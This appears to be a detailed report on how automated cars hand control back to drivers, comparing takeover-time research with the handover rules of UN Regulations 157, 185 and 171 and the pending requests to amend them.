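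Gold and colleagues also measured peak acceleration, which is high when a driver brakes or swerves hard. In the five-second condition, it averaged 6.8 m/s² after automated driving and 2.9 m/s² in manual driving. In the seven-second condition, it averaged 5.7 and 1.8 m/s². The manual groups contained only five and eight people, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the two extra seconds clearly did not make up for the drivers' lack of attention to traffic during automated driving.

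Drivers take much longer to resume control when they are not under time pressure. Eriksson and Stanton, in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), asked 26 drivers to read a newspaper or monitor the system, then resume control in non-dangerous conditions. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), and significantly longer when they had been reading. Eriksson, Petermeijer, Zimmermann and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, cite a median difference of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds between handovers with and without time pressure.

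*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average of the 520 mean takeover times was 2.72 seconds. In experiments that directly compared short and long warnings, drivers given the long warning took 1.35 seconds longer to take over on average.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a difference between what drivers can do and what they are motivated to do. A driver with plenty of time may adjust the seat and check the mirrors before touching the wheel. The 25.7-second takeover and a two-second response in front of a crashed car both partly reflect how much time the experimenters gave, so they don't prove that the slower driver needed 25.7 seconds or that two seconds is enough.

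### Testing the ten-second handover

The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) comes closer to testing Regulation 157. The research agency Lacuna carried out the study with University College London and Loughborough University, and analysed data from 87 people across two simulators. Each person completed eight short drives. The car issued a transition demand either as it approached roadworks at 68 mph or as congestion cleared at 37 mph. Before the demand, participants watched a film on a phone in a cradle, played Tetris on a handheld phone, read a magazine, solved a puzzle, drank water, mimed eating popcorn, or did nothing.

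The participants did not know about the ten-second rule. They had up to 30 seconds and were told to take over as soon as they felt ready and safe. Mean takeover times ranged from about three seconds with no activity to just over five with the handheld phone. Individual times ranged from 0.7 seconds, after drinking water, to 24.4 seconds, after reading a magazine. Some people took more than ten seconds, and a few took as long as 15 even when they had been doing nothing.

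Small physical tasks caused some of the delay. Several participants at UCL stopped to put the lid back on a pen before they took the wheel. Others responded quickly because they skipped such steps and drove while still holding the pen or a cup. Eye tracking showed that participants looked mostly at the road and the speedometer and rarely at the mirrors. Most met the ten-second figure comfortably but did not use the remaining time to check what was behind them.

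Simulators may not reliably show exactly how many seconds drivers need on a road. Participants may respond more slowly than they would on a road because they face no physical danger, but they may also respond faster because they know a demand is coming. The UK drives lasted only two to four minutes before the demand, so participants had little time to become bored or drowsy.

There is much less evidence from real vehicles. Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, warns that real-car times can differ substantially from simulator times. It cites records of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, whose mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Such records usually come from test drivers who are watching the road, so they are weak evidence of how quickly a driver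 who has been reading would take over.

In test-track experiments, drivers responded to transition demands and dealt with the hazards that followed, which is somewhat reassuring. But for up to 15 seconds after the demand, they looked at the road ahead less than manual drivers did. Drivers in Braunschweig took about as long to check their mirrors and speed.

In other cases, the car gives the driver no usable time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, published in September 2025, reports real-vehicle tests that included situations in which two cars drifted out of their lanes. On average, one car issued its request 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Regulation 157 requires an automated lane keeping system to keep driving during the demand, which neither car did, so the driver's ten seconds depend heavily on the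 car's performance.

Better road data may be slow to arrive. *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, an article in the German motor trade publication Autohaus, reports that Mercedes and BMW are abandoning Level 3 for the time being. With fewer Level 3 cars on sale, researchers can study handovers by fewer ordinary drivers.

### Why an average is the wrong figure

A safety rule has to work for whoever is in the driver's seat, and some drivers take much longer to respond than average. Even if the average is four seconds, a ten-second wait may not be long enough for everyone. Stanton and Eriksson therefore argue that designers should work from the whole range of response times. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* likewise treats takeover time as the minimum length of a sufficient warning.

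The UK results allow a rough estimate of how often takeovers are very slow. In the handheld-phone trials at UCL, the mean takeover time was 4.58 seconds and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 3.18 seconds. A log-normal curve has the long right-hand tail typical of response times. Fitted to those two numbers, it has a median of 3.76 seconds, very close to the measured median of 3.74. On that curve, about 6% of takeovers last longer than ten seconds.

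When participants had no activity, their mean takeover time was about 3.1 seconds, and by the same calculation 1.4% of takeovers would last more than ten seconds at roadworks and 2.6% in congestion. Using the phone added 1.5 seconds to the mean but made takeovers this late two to four times as likely. These percentages are estimates from a fitted curve, not counts, and many of the measured distributions had more than one peak. Still, the calculation shows that an apparently small change in the average can hide a large change in the number of late drivers.

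Even a small failure rate matters if handovers are common. If a fleet of cars issued 100,000 transition demands a day to people using phones, and each car began to stop after exactly ten seconds, a 6% failure rate would mean 6,000 cars a day beginning to stop on motorways.

In the UK study, the long takeover times tended to come from the same participants across different activities, so the tail isn't just random variation. A habitually slow driver may face the same difficulty at every demand, even if most drivers respond quickly.

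Zhang and colleagues point out that published averages are also too low because they leave out participants who never responded. DEKRA's *Great need for research into human takeover from automated driving* reports that participants in the German testing organisation's experiment had their hands on the wheel after 5.1 seconds on average, but four made no attempt to take over. In addition, 92 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis tested the same people repeatedly, and drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over, but a driver who gets a demand once every few months has no such practice.

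Designing for the very slowest driver is arguably a mistake, because no waiting time is long enough for someone who has fainted, and some slow responses in these experiments came from people who had no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe warning time because averages from experiments cannot establish the risk of a crash. In an earlier survey of 17 studies, which they cite, Walch and colleagues judged that ten seconds seemed adequate. Ten seconds may be enough for most drivers, but that leaves open what the car should do for the rest.

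### Phones, age, traffic and sleep

Zhang and colleagues calculated how various conditions change the mean takeover time, using experiments that compared those conditions directly.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Doing a visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Other traffic nearby (five or fewer studies) | +0.49 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand (five or fewer studies) | +1.19 s |
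| Sound instead of a visual signal alone (five or fewer studies) | −1.41 s |

The last result supports Regulation 157's requirement that a visual signal be accompanied by at least one other kind. The handheld-device result is the most important for drivers. A statistical model that adjusts for other differences between the studies gives a smaller effect in the same direction, of about 0.6 seconds. Moving the arms from a device to the wheel takes time even if the driver has already understood the demand. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not be allowed handheld tasks where a takeover could be urgent.

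Phones also affect what drivers do after taking over. At UCL, only 12% of participants fully put away the handheld phone, whereas about 90% put away a magazine. Many could not work out how to stop the game and kept glancing at it while driving. When the phone was in a cradle, many took the wheel without pausing the film. Regulation 157's rule on suspending films and games does not apply to the phone in either case.

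Six experiments compared younger and older groups of drivers, some with average ages as far apart as 20 and 70, and found no consistent difference in takeover time. Older people generally react more slowly, but they may compensate by taking over promptly or becoming less absorbed in other activities. Researchers have tested few drivers over 80, so this finding may not hold for them.

Drivers take over more slowly in traffic because they have more to look at before they can act safely. The type of situation made only a slight difference in Braunschweig, and in the UK study drivers took less than half a second longer at roadworks than when congestion cleared. The UK researchers note, however, that a car at motorway speed covers about 15 metres in half a second. More importantly, traffic leaves less room for mistakes, an effect that takeover time doesn't measure.

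In early results from a second study, Kuehn and colleagues found that drivers with nothing else to do could not stay alert during long periods of automated driving. People short of sleep were affected most, but others were affected too. A film or game may therefore help keep a driver awake, even though it slows their response to a demand. If a rule banned every other activity, drivers might fall asleep while trying to watch the road.

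People who have just woken are often groggy, a state known as sleep inertia, unlike people who have only closed their eyes for an experiment. The 1.19-second figure does not measure how well a newly woken driver would drive. Zhang and colleagues could not include drowsiness in their analysis because too few studies had recorded it. They give a sleeping driver as an example of the extreme cases that cause accidents but don't show up in an average.

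### Blinks, eyelids and head movements

Regulation 157 addresses the risk of a sleeping driver with an availability check, which relies on signs such as blinking, eye closure and head movements. These signs can help to show that a driver is awake, but they may not show that the driver could take over.

The takeover experiments indirectly test the availability check. A person playing Tetris is awake, blinks and moves their hands, so nearly all the Tetris players would presumably have passed such a check. Yet in Braunschweig some participants failed to take over within ten seconds, and the simulated car had to stop. The check can therefore confirm that a driver is available in the regulation's sense, but not that they can respond in time.

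If a driver's eyes stay shut, the system can reasonably treat the driver as unavailable. Open eyes are weaker evidence that the driver is available, because the driver may still be drowsy, absorbed in a film or confused about what the car is doing. Blinking is also weak evidence, because drowsy people blink too.

Head and gaze direction reveal more, but they can overstate or understate a driver's attention. In the UK study, people who had chosen to watch a recorded talk tended to look around while they listened, so camera data might have made them seem more attentive than they were. Some magazine readers frequently glanced up at the road, which made them more aware than their head position suggested. At the handover, most UK participants would probably have passed the regulation's attentiveness test by looking at the road, although they rarely checked a mirror.

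Drivers also adapt to monitoring. The Leeds system switched off when people looked away, and about half of them learned by the third time to keep their head and eyes towards the road. Only one person triggered all nine possible switch-offs. The monitoring changed where people looked, but it could not detect whether they were thinking about the traffic.

The Leeds experiment also shows the danger of responding to inattention by handing over control. The system did this when the driver had been looking elsewhere, and the driver's gaze then remained erratic for up to 40 seconds. Regulation 157 is more cautious, because the car keeps driving while it prompts the driver to pay attention again.

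Cameras sometimes fail to record a driver's eyes. Merat and colleagues analysed only 37 of the 46 drivers who completed their laboratory study because of gaps in the eye-tracking data. Recording is harder on the road, where sunglasses and low sun can interfere. The regulation sensibly errs on the side of treating drivers whose eyes can't be recorded as unavailable, though this causes unnecessary warnings for people who are able to drive.

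### When a slow driver is not a danger

A good reply to much of this evidence is that, under Regulation 157, the car keeps driving throughout the ten seconds and then brings itself to a stop if the driver has not taken over. At 130 km/h, braking at 4 m/s² takes another nine seconds, so at least 19 seconds pass between the demand and a standstill. A driver who needs 15 seconds can still take over while the car is slowing down.

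The reply also weakens some of the most alarming results. Gold and colleagues gave drivers five or seven seconds to avoid a crashed vehicle, whereas Regulation 157 makes the car responsible for avoiding such a collision. In the Leeds experiment, the automation switched off whether or not the driver was ready. Neither experiment tested a car that keeps driving until a person has taken over.

Kuehn and colleagues did simulate such a car, which stayed in its lane, kept its distance from other vehicles and stopped if the driver had not taken over after ten seconds. Drivers who had been using the automation braked for a critical event no later than manual drivers and left no less distance to the vehicle in front. Collisions and critical situations followed some takeovers, but they were about as common in purely manual driving. Heavily distracted drivers drove somewhat more slowly after taking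 over, which Kuehn and colleagues interpret as caution.

However, these results depend on the simulated system recognising all its limits and never giving a false alarm. A real system that misses the roadworks will not issue the demand in time, and one with a severe failure may not be able to drive for another ten seconds. The reply therefore depends on how well the car can cope on its own, which takeover experiments do not measure.

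### The danger of a hasty takeover

A driver who responds too quickly to a transition demand switches the system off before understanding the traffic. The car then no longer has to keep driving safely on its own, and the driver loses the safety fallback that a slow response would have activated.

Giving drivers more time does not necessarily make them check their mirrors. Gold and colleagues found that drivers checked their mirrors and looked over their shoulders more often with seven seconds than with five, so extra time can help when there is an obvious obstacle to avoid. But the UK participants had 30 seconds, typically used fewer than five, and still rarely looked in the mirrors. Many seem to have treated the demand as an instruction to grab the wheel. An escalating alarm may well strengthen that impulse, although the UK study did not test one.

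*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites work by Gruden and colleagues in which some drivers braked but could do nothing more to prevent a collision. Under Regulation 157, such a driver could take over by braking with a hand on the wheel, without passing the attentiveness test.

How control passes to the driver may matter as much as how long it takes. At UCL, any input on the wheel or pedals counted as taking over, and 12% of participants had fully put away the handheld phone. At Loughborough, participants first had to say "Ready to drive", and a researcher then gave them control; 83% had put the phone away. Takeovers there were slightly slower, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 24 of the 87 participants were at Loughborough and the simulators differed, so the spoken confirmation may not be why a larger share put the phone away there.

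The UK researchers recommend that the car explain why the driver must take over, and that drivers be told explicitly to put everything down and look around before doing so. Kuehn and colleagues suggest that assistance such as emergency braking remain active after the handover, as Regulation 157 provides. That could prevent some collisions with a vehicle ahead, but it would help less when a driver changes lanes into a motorcycle they have not seen.

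### The danger of stopping in a live lane

If the driver does not respond and the car cannot reach the hard shoulder, it may stop in its lane. Stopping there removes the immediate danger of a car with no capable driver, but it shifts some of the risk to the people behind. A following driver who is travelling at 130 km/h, takes one second to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 145 metres to stop, and more on a wet road. Hazard lights help only if that driver sees them in time, and a lorry may block the view until it changes lanes.

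A longer wait would reduce the number of these stops. On the curve fitted to the UCL phone results, about 6% of drivers have not taken over after ten seconds, and 0.4% after twenty. The 0.4% figure is very uncertain because it depends on the extreme end of the curve. However, if the driver cannot respond at all, a car at 130 km/h travels a further 361 metres with nobody in control during the extra ten seconds. Regulation 157 permits either wait.

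In some situations it may be better not to ask the driver to take over. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites studies in which drivers found it almost impossible to stabilise the car after certain takeovers. Those studies recommended that the car stop by itself without issuing a demand. This removes human control where the driver has little chance of exercising it, and makes it more important that the car stops well.

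Another option is to fit the time to the driver. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) investigates this in a simulator, where drivers doing a memory task at 100 km/h received a demand seven seconds before they would reach a collision site. They then rated, from −10 to +10, how many seconds more or less they would have preferred. A manufacturer could also adapt how long the car waits before it begins to stop. If the camera shows a driver putting down a book and reaching for the wheel, the car could keep driving for a few more seconds, but if the driver's eyes are closed, it could begin to stop as soon as the ten seconds are over.

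## UN Regulation 185: a safety case in place of fixed times

UN Regulation 185 covers automated driving in general, from motorway systems to driverless shuttles, and has no equivalent of Regulation 157's ten-second wait. The manufacturer works out how much time drivers need and justifies that choice in a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough, which an approval authority reviews. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) contains the same technical requirements for use under a different treaty.

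The regulation applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Each system must perform the entire dynamic driving task within its own operational design domain. The same rules must therefore work for a car leaving a motorway at 130 km/h and a shuttle crossing a campus at 20 km/h, and a single waiting time is unlikely to suit both.

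### Adopted by the forum, not yet in force

WP.29 voted for both texts on 24 June 2026. UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, expected them to take effect in about a month, but the treaty procedure for Regulation 185 takes longer. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the parties to its 1958 vehicle agreement on 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, and would enter into force the same day. The six months end on 30 January 2027, so as of early December 2026 Regulation 185 is still a draft in treaty law.

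A country that objects to the regulation, or gives notice that it will not apply it from that date, is not bound by it even if others are. Countries that do apply it recognise one another's approvals (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

GTR 26 has less legal force because it binds no manufacturer until a country writes it into national law. It belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. According to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, each member should next start a process to incorporate all or part of the text, or explain in writing why it cannot. China is drafting mandatory standards with more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4 and for user training, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems*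 (2026). NHTSA is consulting until July 2027 on an update to its voluntary guidance.

### How a safety case works

Regulation 185 covers the manufacturer as well as the vehicle. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, which is a set of company procedures for finding and controlling risks from design to retirement. Authorities audit this system. The manufacturer must also write a safety case for each automated feature, made up of claims, arguments and evidence. The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles' performance and report safety problems to the authority.

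At the WP.29 session in March 2026, Japan's representative said that the drafts rely more on these three elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The general standard is that of a competent and careful human driver, as in Regulation 157.

A manufacturer might seek approval for a motorway system that lets drivers play games on their phones. The manufacturer might claim in its safety case that handovers at roadworks are safe. The argument could be that the car's map shows roadworks a kilometre ahead, which at 130 km/h leaves the driver about 23 seconds before the car has to begin a gentle stop. The evidence might include a simulator trial of handovers and test-track runs of the stop. The authority could ask how many participants needed more than 23 seconds, whether the trial included tired drivers, and what the car does when the roadworks are not on the map.

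Regulation 157 does not require manufacturers to answer the first of those questions. A demanding authority could therefore learn more about real handovers from a safety case than from a Regulation 157 approval, although a less demanding authority could accept a weak trial.

The drafters have written a guidance and interpretation document to make authorities more consistent. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) reports that WP.29 may adopt it in March 2027. If nobody blocks the regulation, authorities could start assessing safety cases about two months earlier.

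### Features with and without a fallback user

Regulation 185 divides automated features into two classes. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, describes an ADSF-1 as a feature that needs a fallback user to resume control on request, and an ADSF-2 as one that works without a fallback user. The classes roughly match SAE Level 3 and Level 4. A vehicle using an ADSF-2 may have no human on board, though national law may require someone to supervise it remotely.

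The handover rules matter most for an ADSF-1, because its design relies on someone taking over. They also matter for an ADSF-2 with a steering wheel, because a passenger who has slept through most of a journey may wake and ask to drive the last few kilometres. The car doesn't need that person to drive, but it could still hand control to someone who is unfit to do so.

### From availability to a stop

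Regulation 185 uses a "deactivation procedure" where Regulation 157 uses a transition demand. This procedure is the process by which control passes from the system to the user, and either the system or the user can start it. When the system starts it, the procedure includes what other rules call a transition demand.

Before transferring control from an ADSF-1, the system must verify that the fallback user is ready. It first assesses whether the user is available to take the role of driver. During the procedure, it checks whether the user is "suitably engaged", which includes having contact with the steering wheel and directing their gaze to "the driving task relevant area". Regulation 157 makes a similar distinction between driver availability and driver attentiveness.

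If no fallback user is available, or the user fails to respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the stable state that a car reaches through what Regulation 157 calls a minimum risk manoeuvre.

The table compares the figures in Regulation 157 with the corresponding rules in the new texts.

| Subject | Regulation 157 | Regulation 185 and GTR 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before the car starts to stop | At least 10 s | The time available for the transition, with no fixed figure |
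| Escalation of the warning | Within 4 s | No duty to escalate |
| Films and games on built-in displays | Suspended when the demand begins | No duty to suspend them |
| Driver availability | Two signs within the last 30 s, then a 15 s warning | A duty to assess availability |
| Braking while coming to a stop | Normally no more than 4 m/s² | 4 m/s², in an annex to GTR 26 |
| Visual images of an event | None | From 7 s before to 7 s after |

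GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of documents on the availability rule mention no counterpart to the 30-second and 15-second intervals. The braking figure remains, but in a different role. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) places it in a table in Annex 5 of GTR 26, beside fallback to a mitigated risk condition. A draft of that annex covered test scenarios and how a system should behave in them, so the figure may not limit every stop.

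The images are new, and they could show investigators details that Regulation 157's list of timestamps cannot, such as whether cones were blocking the lane. But seven seconds is short compared with a handover. If a transition demand began 16 seconds before a collision and the recording interval centred on the collision, the images would start nine seconds into the demand and miss the moment the system issued it.

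### The requests to rewrite the handover

In late September 2026, three months after the vote, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a non-profit that campaigns for safer roads, submitted eight requests to change the handover rules. GlobalAutoRegs summarises all eight. The requests show what a regulation can omit when it states the aim of a safe handover but leaves the steps to manufacturers.

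The adopted text does not clearly define when a system-initiated deactivation procedure begins. Two minutes before a motorway exit, a car might tell the driver to get ready, then issue the actual demand 20 seconds before it needs a response. If the early notice counts as the start, the procedure is already being timed while the driver is still reading. The five sponsors want to specify that an advance notice does not start the procedure. Manufacturers could then give early notice, which probably helps, without triggering duties meant for the handover.

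Another request would add the warnings missing from the text. The car would have to use a visual signal and either a sound or a haptic signal throughout the procedure. If the user had not begun to re-engage within an expected time, the signals would have to become stronger or more frequent. They would ease off once the user was responding with enough time left. The car would have to use a haptic signal whenever the user had to respond immediately. Regulation 157 already requires most of this, but the sponsors leave the "expected time" to the manufacturer instead of fixing it.

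The adopted text also does not require the car to stop a film when the procedure begins. The sponsors want the car to suspend any activity that it provides and that the user may do only because the car is driving. Music and navigation could continue, since drivers may use them at any time. As under Regulation 157, the rule would not cover phones, so the change would close a gap in the text but leave much of the practical problem unsolved.

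The text also lacks a method for the transfer itself. Under the proposal, the system would keep safe control until the procedure was complete and gradually reduce its steering and braking as the user took over. If the vehicle began to respond unsafely, the system could increase its control again. The proposal goes further than Regulation 157, which does not provide for the system to take back the driving.

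That could help a driver who grabs the wheel before understanding the traffic, as drivers often did in the takeover experiments. It could also block a swerve the driver needs to make, a risk Regulation 157 also creates by letting the system suppress the driver's inputs. The system would determine how much control the driver had until the procedure ended.

The sponsors want three changes to the "suitably engaged" test. They want the user to be in a physical position to operate the controls, because someone leaning across from the passenger seat can touch a steering wheel. They also want the user to have shown an appropriate response to the transition, which neither a hand on the wheel nor a forward gaze proves. Finally, they want the test to allow the user's gaze to move between several relevant areas. The text refers to only one, so a literal reading could count a driver as disengaged for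 checking a mirror, which drivers in the experiments often failed to do.

The wording may refer to a single area partly because of an editing accident. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* reports that a draft of GTR 26 contained the phrase "a the driving task relevant area", which the drafters corrected by deleting the "a". If they had deleted "the" instead, looking at any one relevant area might have been enough.

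Two requests deal with what happens when the handover fails. The first would require the system to end the procedure and bring the car to a mitigated risk condition if the user is not suitably engaged when the available time runs out. The car would also have to tell the user promptly that the procedure had ended, and why. If the user had started the procedure, the car could go back to driving itself instead. The second would amend the paragraph on ADSF-1 fallback so that the car must also stop if there was never enough time for a transition or if it could not complete one.

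AUTOCRYPT says the regulation already includes stopping for an unresponsive user, and the sponsors call the second of these requests a clarification. A user who responds inadequately is a harder case. A driver who has one hand on the wheel but is still looking at a phone has arguably responded, and the text does not plainly state that the car must then refuse to hand over control.

The last request concerns an ADSF-2 whose user asks to drive. The sponsors warn that the text could be read as requiring the system to begin deactivation whenever the user asks. They want deactivation to begin only if the system judges the user available by the standard that applies to the fallback user of an ADSF-1. This limits the user's power to intervene, but there is little reason for a car that can finish the journey safely to hand over to someone who can't drive.

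Canada separately asked for clearer wording on where the car may come to rest, such as the lane, the hard shoulder or a parking space. It also wants to require the system to select a mitigated risk condition as well as try to reach one. In July, the drafters had already removed provisions about the chosen stopping place from the draft guidance. They also postponed the question of what follows if that place contributes to a collision, which is the most important question for a car stopped in a live lane.

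The working group had the requests on its agenda in Sydney in October and meets next in The Hague from 7 to 11 December. Its list of future work includes deactivation and how a fallback user resumes control, so it too seems to consider these rules unfinished. But the group decides by consensus and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts. Cars approved in the meantime will have good warnings and a sensible handover only if the manufacturer chose them or the authority insisted on them.

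According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, none of the eight requests specifies a number of seconds. The sponsors want the regulation to set the order of events and leave the timing to the safety case. This approach falls between those of the two regulations and would correct most of the defects the sponsors identify.

### Fixed numbers or flexible duties

The case for flexible duties is strongest where a single fixed time does not suit every driver or vehicle. Regulation 157 allows the same ten seconds for a driver who is doing nothing as for one holding a phone, whereas a safety case can allow the phone user longer. A safety case can also cover a vehicle that the drafters did not foresee. AAMVA (2026), the association of North American motor vehicle administrators, supports the draft GTR because it states what a system must accomplish without prescribing its sensors or software. AAMVA also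 wants the United States to adopt the provisions on takeover requests and transition periods.

It is easier to check whether a car waited ten seconds than whether it drove as well as a competent and careful human. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, supported adopting GTR 26 but objected that this benchmark has no objective criteria, and asked for measurable results in defined scenarios. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation that often wants stricter rules than the industry does, made almost the same criticism. It accepts the comparison with a human driver as a general idea but considers it insufficient without a way to measure it.

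A July 2026 proposal for the guidance document describes the competent and careful driver as a general concept and calls for manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply it. Two manufacturers could therefore assume different drivers, for example one who needs six seconds to take over and one who needs fifteen, and each could present a coherent safety case.

The Alliance and Consumer Reports disagree about who should check a safety case. The Alliance thinks the rules already reach too far into companies' internal procedures, including the qualifications of simulation staff, and doubts that outside review removes the subjectivity. Consumer Reports fears that without independent assessment a safety case becomes a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough. AAMVA also wants independent review, along with published summaries.

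Consumer Reports' argument is the more convincing one, at least for handovers. The manufacturer chooses the participants in its trials, the tasks they perform and when to stop timing, and the takeover experiments show how much each choice changes the result. The objection is strongest in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator mostly acts after sale. Under Regulation 185, an authority must review the safety case before approval, though its expertise limits how good that review can be. The United Kingdom has also pointed out that the regulation has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements.

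Fixed numbers matter to drivers as well as inspectors. Someone who rents a car can't read its safety case, and if one model allows eight seconds to take over and another allows thirty, habits learned in the second could be dangerous in the first. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, asks for the fallback user's role to be transparent and consistent across regulations. It also warns against underestimating what the rules demand of these users, and argues that responsibility should not pass to them while the system is driving. That principle is hard to apply when the start or end of the handover is unclear, because nobody can say exactly when the system stopped driving.

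Monitoring in service could eventually settle some of these disputes if the reports contain the right information. The FIA calls operational experience the true test and wants the rules to change as evidence accumulates. Consumer Reports asks that the reports state whether the system issued a request to intervene or began a stop, and how far vehicles travelled with the system engaged. For assessing handovers, the number of demands would be more useful than the distance. Fifty stops after unanswered demands would be alarming out of 1,000 demands, but much less so out of a million.

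A regulation could combine a minimum waiting time with a safety case by guaranteeing every driver ten seconds whenever the car can still drive, and requiring the manufacturer to show that its drivers do not need more. Regulation 185 requires only the safety case. Under the exemption listed for a vote in June, a manufacturer that wants a waiting time shorter than ten seconds could choose Regulation 185 and argue for it in the safety case.

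## UN Regulation 171: assistance that needs constant supervision

UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which control steering and speed while the driver supervises them. They are SAE Level 2 systems, so the driver remains responsible for the dynamic driving task. According to the introduction to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), there is "no transfer in the driver's responsibility for control of the vehicle". The driver must be ready to intervene at all times, whether or not the car gives a warning, whereas Regulation 157 requires the driver to respond when the car issues a transition demand.

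### Full power to intervene, but no guaranteed notice

The driver has more formal control than under Regulation 157. They must be able to switch the system off at any time, and the paragraph on switching off contains no exception for emergency manoeuvres. The driver can override the system's steering by turning the wheel, which must take no more than 50 newtons of force, roughly what it takes to lift a 5 kg bag. If the driver brakes harder than the system, this overrides its speed control, which stays off until the driver takes a separate action to resume it.

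The driver is much less assured of advance warning. If the system detects that it is approaching one of its limits, it must tell the driver with "appropriate lead time", which the regulation does not quantify. If it detects that it has passed a limit, it must notify the driver immediately and end its assistance in a way the driver can manage. The system is not required to keep driving for ten seconds before it ends its assistance.

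The system may be unable to detect some of its limits. The manufacturer must document these and satisfy the approval authority that they don't make the system unsafe. For example, the system might mistake old lane markings in roadworks for the current ones and steer the car towards a barrier. It would give no warning because it had detected nothing wrong, so the driver would have to notice the mistake and steer away.

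### How the car checks hands and eyes

The car must monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and where the driver is looking. It must use eye gaze to tell where the driver is looking, but it may use head position if it can't determine the gaze or if head position shows sooner that the driver has looked away. Looking at the dashboard does not count as watching the road.

Under the original 2024 version, a car travelling above 10 km/h must respond within the times in the table, counted from the moment the driver looks away or lets go of the wheel.

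| Response | Driver looks away | Driver lets go but keeps watching the road |
|---|---|---|
| First request to look at the road or hold the wheel | 5 s | 10 s |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 s | 20 s |
| Alert to take over steering, or steering and speed, at once | 13 s | No set time |
| Car starts to stop by itself | 18 s | 30 s |

At 130 km/h, a car covers 650 metres in 18 seconds, far less than the 2 kilometres that an automated car may travel under Regulation 157 after its driver loses consciousness. A shorter limit makes sense under Regulation 171 because nobody is competently supervising the system during that time. The manufacturer may also skip stages or start with a more urgent one.

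A driver may satisfy the gaze check by looking back at the road for only 200 milliseconds, although the required time depends on the situation. Without further safeguards, a driver could look at a phone for nearly five seconds, glance up and look down again, covering about 175 metres each time at 130 km/h. The regulation therefore requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances away, for example by demanding a longer look at the road or issuing a request immediately.

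Sleep is harder to detect if the driver's head stays upright and faces forwards. Manufacturers must have a way to check for disengagement when the driver has made no input for a prolonged period, and the regulation gives drowsiness detection as an example. It sets no time limit for this check.

If the driver remains unresponsive, the car must come to a safe stop, much as it does in a minimum risk manoeuvre under Regulation 157. On a motorway, a system that can propose or start lane changes must also be able to move the car towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder when possible and safe. If the driver's inattention leads to more than one of these stops, the manufacturer must prevent the driver from reactivating the system until they restart the car.

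### Hands-free driving and manoeuvres the car starts

The original regulation, in force since 22 September 2024, allowed a system to change lanes when the driver commanded the change or confirmed the system's proposal. Two later series of amendments let the system do more on its own. The 01 series, which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) lists as adopted, allows the system to start manoeuvres without the driver's confirmation (system-initiated manoeuvres) and to drive without asking the driver to hold the wheel.

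According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026), the 02 series goes further by allowing a car on a highway to start and carry out manoeuvres, such as overtaking, while the driver's hands are off the wheel. On other roads, including city streets, the car may start manoeuvres only with the driver's hands on the wheel. WP.29 members adopted the series in June 2026. The same six-month objection period applies as for Regulation 185, so the series can't take effect before late December.

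The 2024 text had already set two conditions for system-initiated manoeuvres. The system must not have detected that the driver is disengaged, and it must give the driver enough notice to react, if possible at least three seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 42 metres in that time. Three seconds may be enough for a driver who is already watching to check the mirrors and veto a lane change, but for one whose attention has wandered, it is barely longer than the average takeover time in the experiments.

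Requirements on manufacturers become stricter as the system is allowed to do more. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the 02 series strengthens driver monitoring and warnings and requires manufacturers to report safety-critical events. A late change described in the same source added the words "while the driver is detected to be disengaged" to an item in the reporting table. Such reports could show how often the car acts while the driver is disengaged.

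GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes a proposal to extend hands-free driving beyond motorways, allowing it at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like roads" under the 01 series. In a version from the carmakers' association OICA, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, these roads have at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a physical separation between directions, and no junctions or marked pedestrian crossings at road level, but pedestrians and cyclists may use them. The driver may look away for five seconds before the first request, and in that time a car at 130 km/h gains about 150 metres on a cyclist travelling at 20 km/h.

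### The objection and the case for expansion

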